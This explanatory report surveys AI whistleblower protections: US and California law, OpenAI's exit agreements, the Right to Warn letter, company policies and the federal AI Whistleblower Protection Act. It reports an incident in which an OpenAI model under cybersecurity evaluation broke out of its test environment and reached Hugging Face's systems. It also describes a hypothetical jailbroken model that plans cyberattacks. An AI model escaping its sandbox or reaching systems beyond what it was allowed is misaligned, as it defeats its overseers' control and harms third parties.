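# Proposals for AI whistleblower protections and what each would require of AI developers

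## Why does existing law leave many AI employees unprotected?

AI whistleblower protections are rules that shield people who learn through their work of danger or wrongdoing inside an AI company and report it. The rules protect them from retaliation by their employer, such as dismissal, demotion, threats or blacklisting. Since 2024, AI employees, legislators, legal scholars, campaign groups and some AI companies have proposed new protections, a few of which are now law.

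Much of the interest in protecting AI whistleblowers comes from a shortage of information. AI developers do most of their safety testing in private, and Bullock and Arnold observe in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that often only the people who helped create a model can identify its risks. Outside audits and pre-release evaluations could give governments more information, but in the United States these were mostly voluntary when they wrote. Employees can supply the missing information, but doing so puts their jobs at risk and sometimes a great deal of money.

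American law protects many whistleblowers, but as of August 2026 Congress had not passed a statute for AI employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes existing law as a patchwork that mostly protects private-sector workers only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing. A warning that a model is dangerous often does not fall into any of these categories.

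### The four parts of a whistleblower law

Whistleblower law is a branch of employment law that limits what an employer may do to a worker who has spoken up. Other laws generally determine whether the company did wrong. A whistleblower statute has to specify who is protected, what they may report, who may receive the report, and what happens to an employer that retaliates. A report that meets the statute's conditions is called a protected disclosure.

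Whistleblower laws usually protect current and former employees. Some also cover job applicants, interns and volunteers, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds. Deciding whether to protect contractors at AI companies is harder. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) say in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study requested by California's governor, that covering contractors would improve accountability but might force developers to build extra reporting channels.

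A worker's report must normally concern something the statute names, such as fraud or a breach of safety rules. Most statutes require only a reasonable belief, so a worker who had good grounds but turns out to be mistaken is still protected.

*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between disclosures to the employer, to government bodies, and to the public, including the press. Under several of the laws below, a worker has full protection when telling a regulator something but loses it by telling a journalist the same thing.

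Statutes differ most in enforcement. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds lists filing deadlines ranging from 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act to three years under the main law for federal staff. Some laws offer a jury trial and others only an administrative hearing. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act prohibits retaliation but gives victims no way to seek relief. Even a law with proper remedies can work slowly. Wilson and colleagues recount that the Labor Department took nearly four years to investigate Boeing whistleblower John Barnett's complaint, and that three more years passed before he gave his deposition.

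### What the existing statutes cover

Federal employees have comparatively broad protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which Congress amended in 2012, covers most of the civil service, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) explains. Under the U.S. Code, these employees may report violations of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". They may report such a danger even if no law has been broken, provided that a disinterested observer who knew the same essential facts could reasonably conclude that the danger existed. The employee's motive does not disqualify the report. But the Act excludes the intelligence agencies and many policy-making posts, and it does not cover the staff of private AI companies.

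Congress has protected private-sector whistleblowers industry by industry. Wilson and colleagues list aviation, food safety, environmental protection, nuclear power and mining among the fields with their own whistleblower laws. Technology has no such law, so AI employees have to look to laws written for other fields, usually two financial statutes.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may not protect many AI employees, because it applies to publicly traded companies and the subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts, while several leading developers have been private. It also centers on financial wrongdoing, and a model can be dangerous without any fraud having occurred. According to the text in the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, the law protects employees who report mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission rules,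 or fraud against shareholders. They may report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, or a supervisor or internal investigator. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor, and may move the case to federal court if there is no final decision within another 180 days. Remedies include reinstatement, back pay with interest and legal costs. Employment contracts cannot waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

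Successful claimants can recover more under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which allows double back pay. But its ban on retaliation covers only people who had reported a possible securities violation to the SEC in writing before the retaliation, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024). This requirement follows a 2018 Supreme Court decision, *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*. An engineer who tells a manager first, as most companies recommend, and loses the job the next day has no retaliation claim under Dodd-Frank.

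State law fills part of the gap. California matters most because many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters there, and its central provision is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. The section protects employees who disclose information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. According to the text published by FindLaw, they may disclose it to a government agency, a person with authority over them, a colleague with power to investigate, or a public body holding an inquiry. An employer that retaliates faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, payable to the employee, on top of other remedies. The section also forbids company policies that block such reports. However, it does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of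 trade secrets, an important exception in an industry that guards its methods closely.

Forty-four states also recognise a "public policy exception", which lets a worker challenge a dismissal that offends the public interest. But Wilson and colleagues report that, in practice, courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statutory violation, so the exception may not cover a warning about a safety risk that breaks no statute.

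### The dangerous model that breaks no law

Bullock and Arnold give an example of a case these laws don't cover. A company trains a new model that outperforms its competitors' models. A routine internal evaluation finds that, with a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets a model past its safeguards), the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think users can easily bypass, and publicly misdescribes the test results. An employee confidentially reports the real results to an appropriate government agency, and the company fires them.

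Before a disaster, it is at best uncertain whether the company has broken the law, though a prosecutor might make some broad criminal statute fit afterward. The employee's protection is therefore uncertain too, because Section 1102.5 requires reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. Sarbanes-Oxley might help if the company were publicly traded and its false statements misled investors, but it would protect the employee for reporting those statements, not the danger itself. Employees would have a weaker claim if the company had released the same model and promised nothing about safety.

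The same problem arises when a company breaks its own safety rules. Bommasani and colleagues point out that releasing a model without following the company's published safety protocol may be plainly risky without violating any existing law. Sayidali and colleagues raise a similar concern about an incident in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They find it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen that risk and warned a government body.

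Tying whistleblower protection to illegality can leave AI employees unprotected because law tends to arrive late in a new field. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts had ruled on it, successors with slightly different technology had appeared, and the Supreme Court did not settle the matter until 2005. An employee worried about next month's model release cannot wait that long. Still, a statute gives the worker, the employer and the court a common reference point, while competent engineers disagree about what counts as dangerous. Companies also have a legitimate interest in their secrets, and Bullock and Arnold accept that an overly broad law might let a disgruntled employee hand technical information to a competitor.

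Some existing laws already protect people who report dangers. Besides the federal staff already described, they cover railroad workers who report "hazardous safety or security conditions". New York protects private-sector employees who report a serious and specific risk to public health or safety, including AI workers whose employment falls under its law. California protects reports of unsafe working conditions, but a notice to staff at the state university CSUDH ties that rule to the safety and health of employees, so it fits reports of workplace hazards better than reports that a model endangers the public. Bommasani and colleagues add that when a government agency buys AI from a private supplier, public-sector protections may in some cases extend to the supplier's staff.

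California has also passed a law specifically for AI developers, SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026. In *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), the whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg call it the strongest state law but think it still leaves out most AI workers. It applies only to companies that train the most capable models, and it covers reports of danger only when the danger is catastrophic, a threshold far above the tens of millions of dollars in Bullock and Arnold's example.

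### OpenAI's exit agreements

Gaps in the statutes matter more when a contract also forbids the employee to speak. In May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the exit agreement that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign. According to her report, as excerpted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agreement included a non-disclosure clause and a non-disparagement clause that forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many people was probably worth millions of dollars.

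Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company's leadership, left without signing. Sayidali and colleagues estimate that he risked nearly $2 million in equity.

OpenAI backed down within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying of the cancellation clause, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". The company also emailed former employees to release them from the non-disparagement terms. It was hard for outsiders to tell how many received that email. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from the period, noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release, and anyone still under the agreement could not say so.

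Kokotajlo took a risk, and press coverage did more than any statute to resolve it in his favour. In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which objected to both confidentiality agreements and whistleblower law's focus on illegal activity.

In July 2024 OpenAI employees filed a complaint with the SEC about the agreements. According to Wilson and colleagues, they alleged that the company had imposed onerous non-disparagement clauses, made staff waive the payments that Congress intended for whistleblowers, and required them to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone from impeding a person's communication with the agency about a possible securities violation.

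The complaint had precedents. The SEC had already charged companies for requiring employees to give notice or get approval before speaking to SEC staff, and for contract terms that limited whistleblower awards. OpenAI's private ownership was no obvious defence, because in 2023 the SEC charged a privately held company, Monolith Resources, over its separation agreements. Even so, the complaint was unresolved in June 2025, and as of that April the SEC's list of enforcement actions under the rule included none against OpenAI. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so an employee cannot sue under it.

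A successful complaint would also have had limited effect, because Rule 21F-17 only protects communication with the SEC about possible violations of securities law. To bring AI safety within that scope, the complainants argued that OpenAI had misled investors by breaking its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out that, on this argument, employees of a developer that made no such commitments would have nothing to report. They write for organisations that campaign for a new federal law, but their point follows from the statute.

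OpenAI's change of policy did not bind other developers, and Bullock and Arnold stress that the law that had allowed the company to propose such terms did not change. A court might well refuse to enforce such a contract against a genuine whistleblower, but few employees will want to risk a lawsuit to find out. Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous survey in which one AI employee did not know of any government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. A single response cannot establish how common this belief is, but it shows how a contract can deter a report that the law would protect.

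### When the employer gives another reason

Employers seldom admit that they dismissed someone for speaking up. In early January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence. She had opposed "adult mode", a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT that Altman had announced the previous October, and had raised concerns about child safety. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firing in February. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and, according to TechSpot, that the decision was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false", according to the Journal's report as quoted in Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026).

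An outsider cannot tell from these accounts which of the two explanations is right. The timing suggests a link, since Sayidali and colleagues report that she was dismissed within weeks of her objections, but a senior employee who disagrees with the company can also face an unrelated complaint. The employer holds most of the evidence that would settle the question (the complaint file, the internal messages, and records of how comparable cases were treated).

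Legislators can shift some of that burden. Under certain statutes, the worker need only show that the report contributed to the decision. California goes further. According to the law firm Work Lawyers' guide to section 1102.5, state law has since 2024 presumed retaliation when punishment closely follows a protected report, and the employer has to rebut the presumption. But objecting to a lawful product is not enough to make a report protected under section 1102.5, so an executive in Beiermeister's position would first have to show reasonable cause to believe that the launch, or something about it, violated a law or regulation. Without that, a claim under the section would fail whatever the employer's motive.

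Some retaliation is harder to identify than a dismissal, which happens on a known date. Another respondent to the anonymous survey expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds lists several kinds of pressure that most whistleblower laws do not cover, including an internal investigation that lasts for years without ending in a sanction and a defamation suit that costs the whistleblower heavily even if it fails.

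## What have AI companies been asked to promise voluntarily?

In June 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, thirteen current and former AI employees asked the leading developers to stop using contracts that silence staff and to open a safer channel for reports, neither of which requires a new law. Campaigners have since pressed the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have done so at least in part. A voluntary promise can cover warnings that the statutes miss, but an employee may have no way to enforce it.

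### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen people signed the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

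The letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued that AI companies have only weak obligations to tell governments what they know about risks, and none to tell civil society. It also argued that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. It therefore asked companies to make four commitments. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, by signatory William Saunders, explained what information each commitment was meant to make available and gave examples of good and bad practice.

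Under the first commitment, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. It would have to remove non-disparagement clauses from its exit paperwork, at least where they cover risk, and not enforce those that people had already signed. This is the least demanding of the four commitments, because it covers only public information and personal opinions that reveal nothing confidential. Even so, Saunders complained that OpenAI had not said whether it would bar critics from ever selling their shares. Staff at a private company often depend on the employer for a chance to sell, so such a bar could hurt them without cancelling any equity.

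The second commitment would require the company to create a "verifiably anonymous" process through which current and former employees could raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Saunders wanted each report to go to all of them at once, so that somebody without a conflict of interest would see it. In his example of a good process, reports go to every board member, an official at a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) if the concern is relevant to it, and a technical expert at a government body with no regulatory power. In his example of a bad one, a hotline leads to a single director, who can tell who is calling and can suppress anything embarrassing. He also hoped the independent organisation would have enough standing to warn the public, without giving details, that it had received several confidential concerns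 and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly.

The third commitment would change the confidentiality agreement. Employees could raise risk-related concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. Saunders defines those narrowly, as information about how a system works that could help another organisation replicate it. A company, however, can define "confidential information" as everything it has not published. If staff openly said at work that they didn't care whether their AI system made fair decisions, an employee who repeated this outside would reveal nothing about the technology but would breach many confidentiality agreements. To keep the commitment, a company would have to narrow its definition of confidential information, and its managers could not quietly reprimand people who post something negative.

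### Going public with confidential information

Under the fourth and most demanding commitment, a company would promise not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but wanted them to remain free to go to the public until then. As Saunders reads it, the commitment covers all confidential information related to the concern, including trade secrets, though the employee should reveal as little as possible.

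The obvious objection to public disclosure is that it cannot be undone. A regulator can keep information confidential, but competitors can read whatever a newspaper prints, and a published account of a weakness in a model's safeguards might help someone exploit it. According to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, similarly arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

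Saunders concedes that companies have a legitimate interest in confidentiality. But he argues that the company designs the reporting process and decides what counts as confidential, and has an incentive to do both in a way that keeps problems quiet. The threat of public disclosure gives it a reason to make the process work. If the process is fair and responsive, he thinks, nobody should ever need to go public.

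That leaves open who decides whether the process has failed, and the letter includes no test for this. In Saunders's example, a company's policy is to respond within 30 days and explain how it will address the concern. The employee hears nothing and then talks to a reporter. Saunders would not defend an employee who ignores a working channel and posts a rant containing intellectual property. Many real disputes would probably fall between these two cases. A company might reply on the twenty-ninth day that it has looked into the matter and disagrees, and the employee might think the investigation was a sham. Saunders says companies should not retaliate against someone who goes public claiming that the process has failed, so the company would bear the consequences of an employee's honest mistake. Few companies are likely to accept that while their trade secrets are at stake. The promise would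 be easier to make if an outside body could rule on whether a response was adequate, but the letter calls only for an independent organisation that can receive concerns.

### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that Karl Koch founded in Berlin, made the more modest request that companies publish their existing whistleblowing policies. AIWI launched the campaign at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill, which Whistleblowing International Network's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) dates to 30 July 2025. More than 35 signatories joined, including former employees of AI companies, legal experts and academics.

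AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, graded six developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral. All six had disclosed that they had a policy, which AIWI calls Level 0 and considers insufficient because an outsider can learn nothing from it. The campaign asked for two further steps:

- **Level 1** is publication of the policy itself. The document should set out whom it protects, what they may report, who investigates and by when, how to appeal, and how to report to the authorities instead. It should also state whether it gives individuals rights that they can enforce.
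- **Level 2** is publication of evidence that the system works. Examples are the number of reports received and resolved, complaints of retaliation, the share of whistleblowers who left the company afterward, and surveys of whether staff know and trust the channel.

According to AIWI's press release (2025), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not published their policies. OpenAI was the only one of the six companies that had. None of the six had reached Level 2.

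AIWI graded only transparency, and states that a company can score well with a poor policy. A company that published figures showing widespread retaliation would still reach Level 2. A low number of reports does not necessarily mean that little is wrong, since staff may be too frightened to use the channel. The grades therefore do not show which company is safest to work for, but they do show where an employee or a legislator could check.

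The case for publication rests partly on AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders, many of whom did not know or understand their company's system. At least one former insider said that managers would automatically learn if an employee took training on internal whistleblowing, which would discourage anyone from asking how the system worked. AIWI also argues that companies risk little by publishing, because a whistleblowing policy describes procedures and contains no trade secrets. Companies in other industries, such as Heineken and Tata Steel, publish theirs, and a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. The Information reports that one AI company, which it does not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

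Internal channels matter because most people try them first. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites SEC data from 2021 in which about three-quarters of successful whistleblowers had first raised their concerns internally. It adds that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. When most whistleblowers start inside the company, most victims of retaliation will have started there too, so the second figure alone is not a reason to avoid internal channels. The two figures also describe different groups of people, so they cannot establish how much riskier an internal report is. The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, does urge caution about internal channels.

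### What the companies have published

OpenAI published its "Raising Concerns Policy" in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025) criticised the policy because its channels ran through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company in any dispute over the complaint. It added that most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and that dismissed staff could lose lucrative future payouts. A promise of non-retaliation may not reassure someone in that position. OpenAI updated the policy in 2026, and The Information judged in a headline that it had overtaken Anthropic's.

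Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), although it had named three internal reporting channels and described its protections in a survey response. In December it published a policy that covers only noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its most capable models. The December policy fills one of the gaps in existing law. Anthropic had not published its separate policies on reports of other misconduct.

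Anthropic's policy meets some of the 2024 letter's requests. Staff, and apparently outside research partners, can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting tool. Anthropic also promises not to retaliate, and to check compliance through monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI knew of no other frontier developer that had publicly committed to monitoring its system. But reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan at the time), or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. The letter's signatories wanted reports to go to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. AIWI's account mentions no appeal to the full board, which an anonymous reporter would need if an executive dismissed their concern.

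AIWI praised Anthropic for publishing without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. But Anthropic published about two weeks before California's SB 53 came into force, which makes it harder to judge whether the company acted without regulatory pressure.

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had at that point published nothing or only fragments. Google's record gives outsiders some reason to want it to publish more. AIWI cites an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google among the bottom three. AIWI also says Google settled a case alleging that it wrongfully dismissed someone who had spoken up about research misconduct. AIWI did not grade Microsoft.

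### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on safety controls. Microsoft did not sign. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four layers of oversight the companies accepted. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor, and designate an independent board committee to oversee the other three layers.

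None of the four layers deals with employee reports. Neither the passages in The Western Journal nor the summary in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contains anything about whistleblowers, retaliation or confidentiality agreements. The closest provision is the board committee, which will receive reports from the teams operating the controls and from the internal and external auditors. This provision does not give engineers outside those teams a right to approach the committee, or protect engineers inside them if a manager objects to their reports. A company could choose to let any employee write to the committee, which would provide part of what the Right to Warn signatories requested. The accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could add a reporting channel later.

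*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. The text says only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), former FTC chair Lina Khan called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure".

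### Enforcing a promise, and withdrawing it

An employee who relied on a company's policy and lost their job anyway would usually have to persuade a court that the policy was a contract. Courts in many American states have held employers to promises in staff handbooks, but employers often add a disclaimer to prevent this. AIWI therefore wants each policy to state whether individuals can enforce it. Anthropic's policy describes internal reports of noncompliance with its scaling policy as legally protected from retaliation, but AIWI was unsure of the legal basis for this. A company cannot extend a statute by declaring that it applies, so unless an existing law covers the report, the employee has only the company's word and any contract claim based on it.

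Regulators are poorly placed to help when a company breaks a voluntary promise to its staff. The FTC can act against deceptive statements, but Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) explains that a statement must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and must be material to the consumer's decision. Such a promise may not be material, since few people choose a chatbot because of how its maker treats whistleblowers. The SEC enforces securities law, so a broken promise to staff would probably concern it only if the promise had misled investors or the company had impeded reports to the SEC. Even if either agency won a case, the employee would not necessarily get their job back.

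Some promises are harder to take back than others. A company that has released a former employee from a non-disparagement clause in writing would struggle to revive it. A reporting channel is easier to withdraw because it depends on continuing money, staff and goodwill, and a company acting voluntarily can close it or send the reports to a different executive. California's SB 53 limits this freedom for the largest developers by requiring them to keep an anonymous internal channel.

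A company can also weaken a whistleblowing policy indirectly, by cutting the commitments whose breaches employees can report. Anthropic, for example, writes its own Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023 (Anthropic's Transparency Hub, 2026), and the fewer commitments it contains, the fewer breaches employees can report. The Institute for Law & AI saw a related danger in the draft of Bommasani and colleagues' report for California, which seemed to suggest protecting warnings about lawful but risky conduct only if the conduct violated company policy. The Institute argued that such a law would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, and urged California to protect people who disclose risks to public safety whether or not the company has broken its own rules.

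## What would the AI Whistleblower Protection Act require?

A federal statute would give AI workers protection that their employers could not withdraw. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), H.R. 3460, whose operative provisions match the Senate's. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, describe the legislation as the first federal bill built for people inside frontier AI companies. It is ten pages long and would create no AI regulator or safety standard. It would forbid employers to punish workers for certain reports about AI, and a punished worker could take a complaint to the Labor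 Department and then to federal court.

### What a worker could report

The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

The bill defines a security vulnerability as a lapse in security that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. For example, an engineer who finds that former staff can still download the newest model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run a copy) could report it without waiting for a theft. The technology has to perform at or above the level "generally considered state-of-the-art" at the time, so a leak of a much older model would probably fall outside the definition. The bill does not specify who decides what counts as state-of-the-art.

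An AI violation can be any violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. This covers far more than safety. For example, a report of securities fraud or illegal exports would qualify if AI was involved. A report of a breach of state law alone would not qualify, which Gitau and colleagues count among the bill's gaps.

A company also commits an AI violation if it fails "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This applies even if the company has not broken any law, so the employee in Bullock and Arnold's example who reports a model's ability to plan cyberattacks would have a good claim.

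Congress already uses the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in the law for federal employees. In 2008, the Federal Circuit appeals court considered the dismissal of Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, who had warned about understaffing. The court looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might come, and how serious it would be. If courts read the AI bill the same way, a warning about a tested model due for release next month should qualify for protection. A researcher who fears that the company's methods will produce uncontrollable systems some years from now would have more trouble qualifying, because that danger, however grave, is remote and hard to specify.

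Under the bill's wording, the violation is the company's poor response to a danger. An employer could therefore argue that an employee who discovers a danger and immediately emails a manager has not yet reported a violation. A court would probably resist this strict reading, because the bill expressly protects reports to supervisors and the employee has done what most companies want.

The bill would protect workers who reasonably believe they are reporting a vulnerability or a violation. This standard matters most where the bill uses the word "appropriately", which it does not define. Engineers often disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, and a worker would not have to prove their view correct, only that a reasonable person could have held it.

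The Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test and reached another company's systems, is a harder case. No person acquired OpenAI's technology, so an employee who gave a warning beforehand would not have been reporting a security vulnerability as the bill defines it. The employee would have had to argue that the company was ignoring a specific danger to public safety or national security, or that the break-in would violate federal computer-crime law. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is certain to succeed, especially since computer-crime law depends on intent and Congress wrote it with human intruders in mind.

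The bill's five-part definition of artificial intelligence covers almost any machine-learning system but excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map navigation. A company that builds its chatbot into office software might claim this exclusion. However, one of the five parts covers machine-learning techniques without mentioning products, which would weaken the company's argument if a whistleblower had reported an AI violation.

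### Who would have protection, and for telling whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, but does not list job applicants. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for work. Protection is not limited to people who work for AI companies, although Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the protected group that way. A nurse who reports that a hospital is ignoring dangerous errors by its AI triage software would have the same rights as a researcher at OpenAI.

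The bill less clearly protects people who test a developer's models for an outside firm, because its definition of an employer depends on payment. The firm pays them, so the developer is not obviously their employer. Gitau and colleagues list contracted evaluators among the safety witnesses the bill could leave unprotected.

A worker could report to the Attorney General, the appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also report within the company to a supervisor, or to a colleague who they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or act. The bill would also protect workers who testify or otherwise help in an official investigation.

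Workers could choose freely between these routes. Unlike Dodd-Frank, the bill would let an engineer who had told only a manager bring a claim. But it does not protect a worker who tells a journalist, the public or an independent safety organisation, so it has no equivalent to the Right to Warn letter's fourth commitment, which covers going public after other processes have failed. It is also doubtful that the bill protects reports to a government body that tests models without regulating anyone, which Saunders suggested as a recipient, because the text refers to regulatory and law enforcement agencies.

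### What the employer could no longer do

An employer could not discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass a worker because of a protected report, or otherwise discriminate against them in the terms of their employment. The ban would also cover indirect retaliation and the terms on which a contractor works.

The bill also covers "post-employment" terms, which are unusually important in an industry where people leave with large shareholdings. If a former employee spoke to a Senate committee and the developer responded by shutting them out of the next share sale, they could argue that the company had retaliated, even though it no longer employed them. The bill would have done less for Kokotajlo, because he put his equity at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement rather than by making a report.

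No contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive or alter the rights in the bill. A non-disclosure agreement, for example, could not take away a worker's protection for telling an agency about a dangerous model. The employer also could not force the worker into arbitration, mediation or another private process before they seek relief. Arbitration normally has no jury and takes place in private, which keeps the evidence and the outcome out of public view.

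Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a non-disclosure clause that appears to forbid whistleblower reports would be unenforceable, but the bill would not ban companies from asking employees to sign one. An employee who did not know the law might therefore obey the clause. By contrast, the SEC can punish a company for such terms under Rule 21F-17.

### How a complaint would proceed

A worker who suffered retaliation would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. Complaints would follow the procedures in section 42121(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in 2000 to protect aviation workers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, investigates such complaints.

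Under the aviation statute, the worker has 90 days from the retaliation to file a complaint. The department notifies the employer, which can respond in writing and meet the investigators. The department then has 60 days to decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe the complaint, although this took years in Barnett's case against Boeing. A worker who files a frivolous complaint or acts in bad faith may have to pay up to $1,000 toward the employer's legal fees.

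The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would require the Labor Department to notify the people named in a complaint, including the employer, but not a safety agency. In aviation cases, the department also notifies the Federal Aviation Administration, so an agency with aviation expertise learns of the alleged danger. Under the AI bill, the department would decide whether the company had punished the worker, but no one would be required to find out whether the model was dangerous.

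The worker has to show that the report was a *contributing factor* in the employer's decision, but not that it was the main reason. If an employer dismissed someone partly because of poor reviews and partly because of a letter to Congress, the letter would be a contributing factor. If the worker proves this on the balance of probabilities, the employer can avoid liability only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report, which is a higher standard than civil courts usually apply. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a Sarbanes-Oxley case about these burdens of proof, the Supreme Court held unanimously that the worker does not also have to prove retaliatory intent.

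If the bill had been in force when OpenAI fired Beiermeister, her objections to "adult mode" had qualified as a protected report, and she had shown that they contributed to her dismissal, OpenAI would have needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her over the discrimination complaint anyway. How the company had treated other executives accused of similar conduct would have become important, and OpenAI would have had to produce the records.

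The bill applies these burdens of proof to complaints before the Labor Department, but its provisions on court cases do not mention them. Sarbanes-Oxley applies them in court as well. The bill bans retaliation "because of" a report, and in several other employment laws the Supreme Court has read those words to require proof that the employer would not have acted but for the protected conduct. Employers could therefore argue that a worker must meet a harder test before a jury than before the department, though Congress probably did not intend that.

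### Returning to work before the final decision

If the investigators find reasonable cause, the department issues a preliminary order under the aviation procedure, which can include reinstatement. Either side then has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing. An objection does not suspend the reinstatement, so the worker can in principle go back to work long before the case ends.

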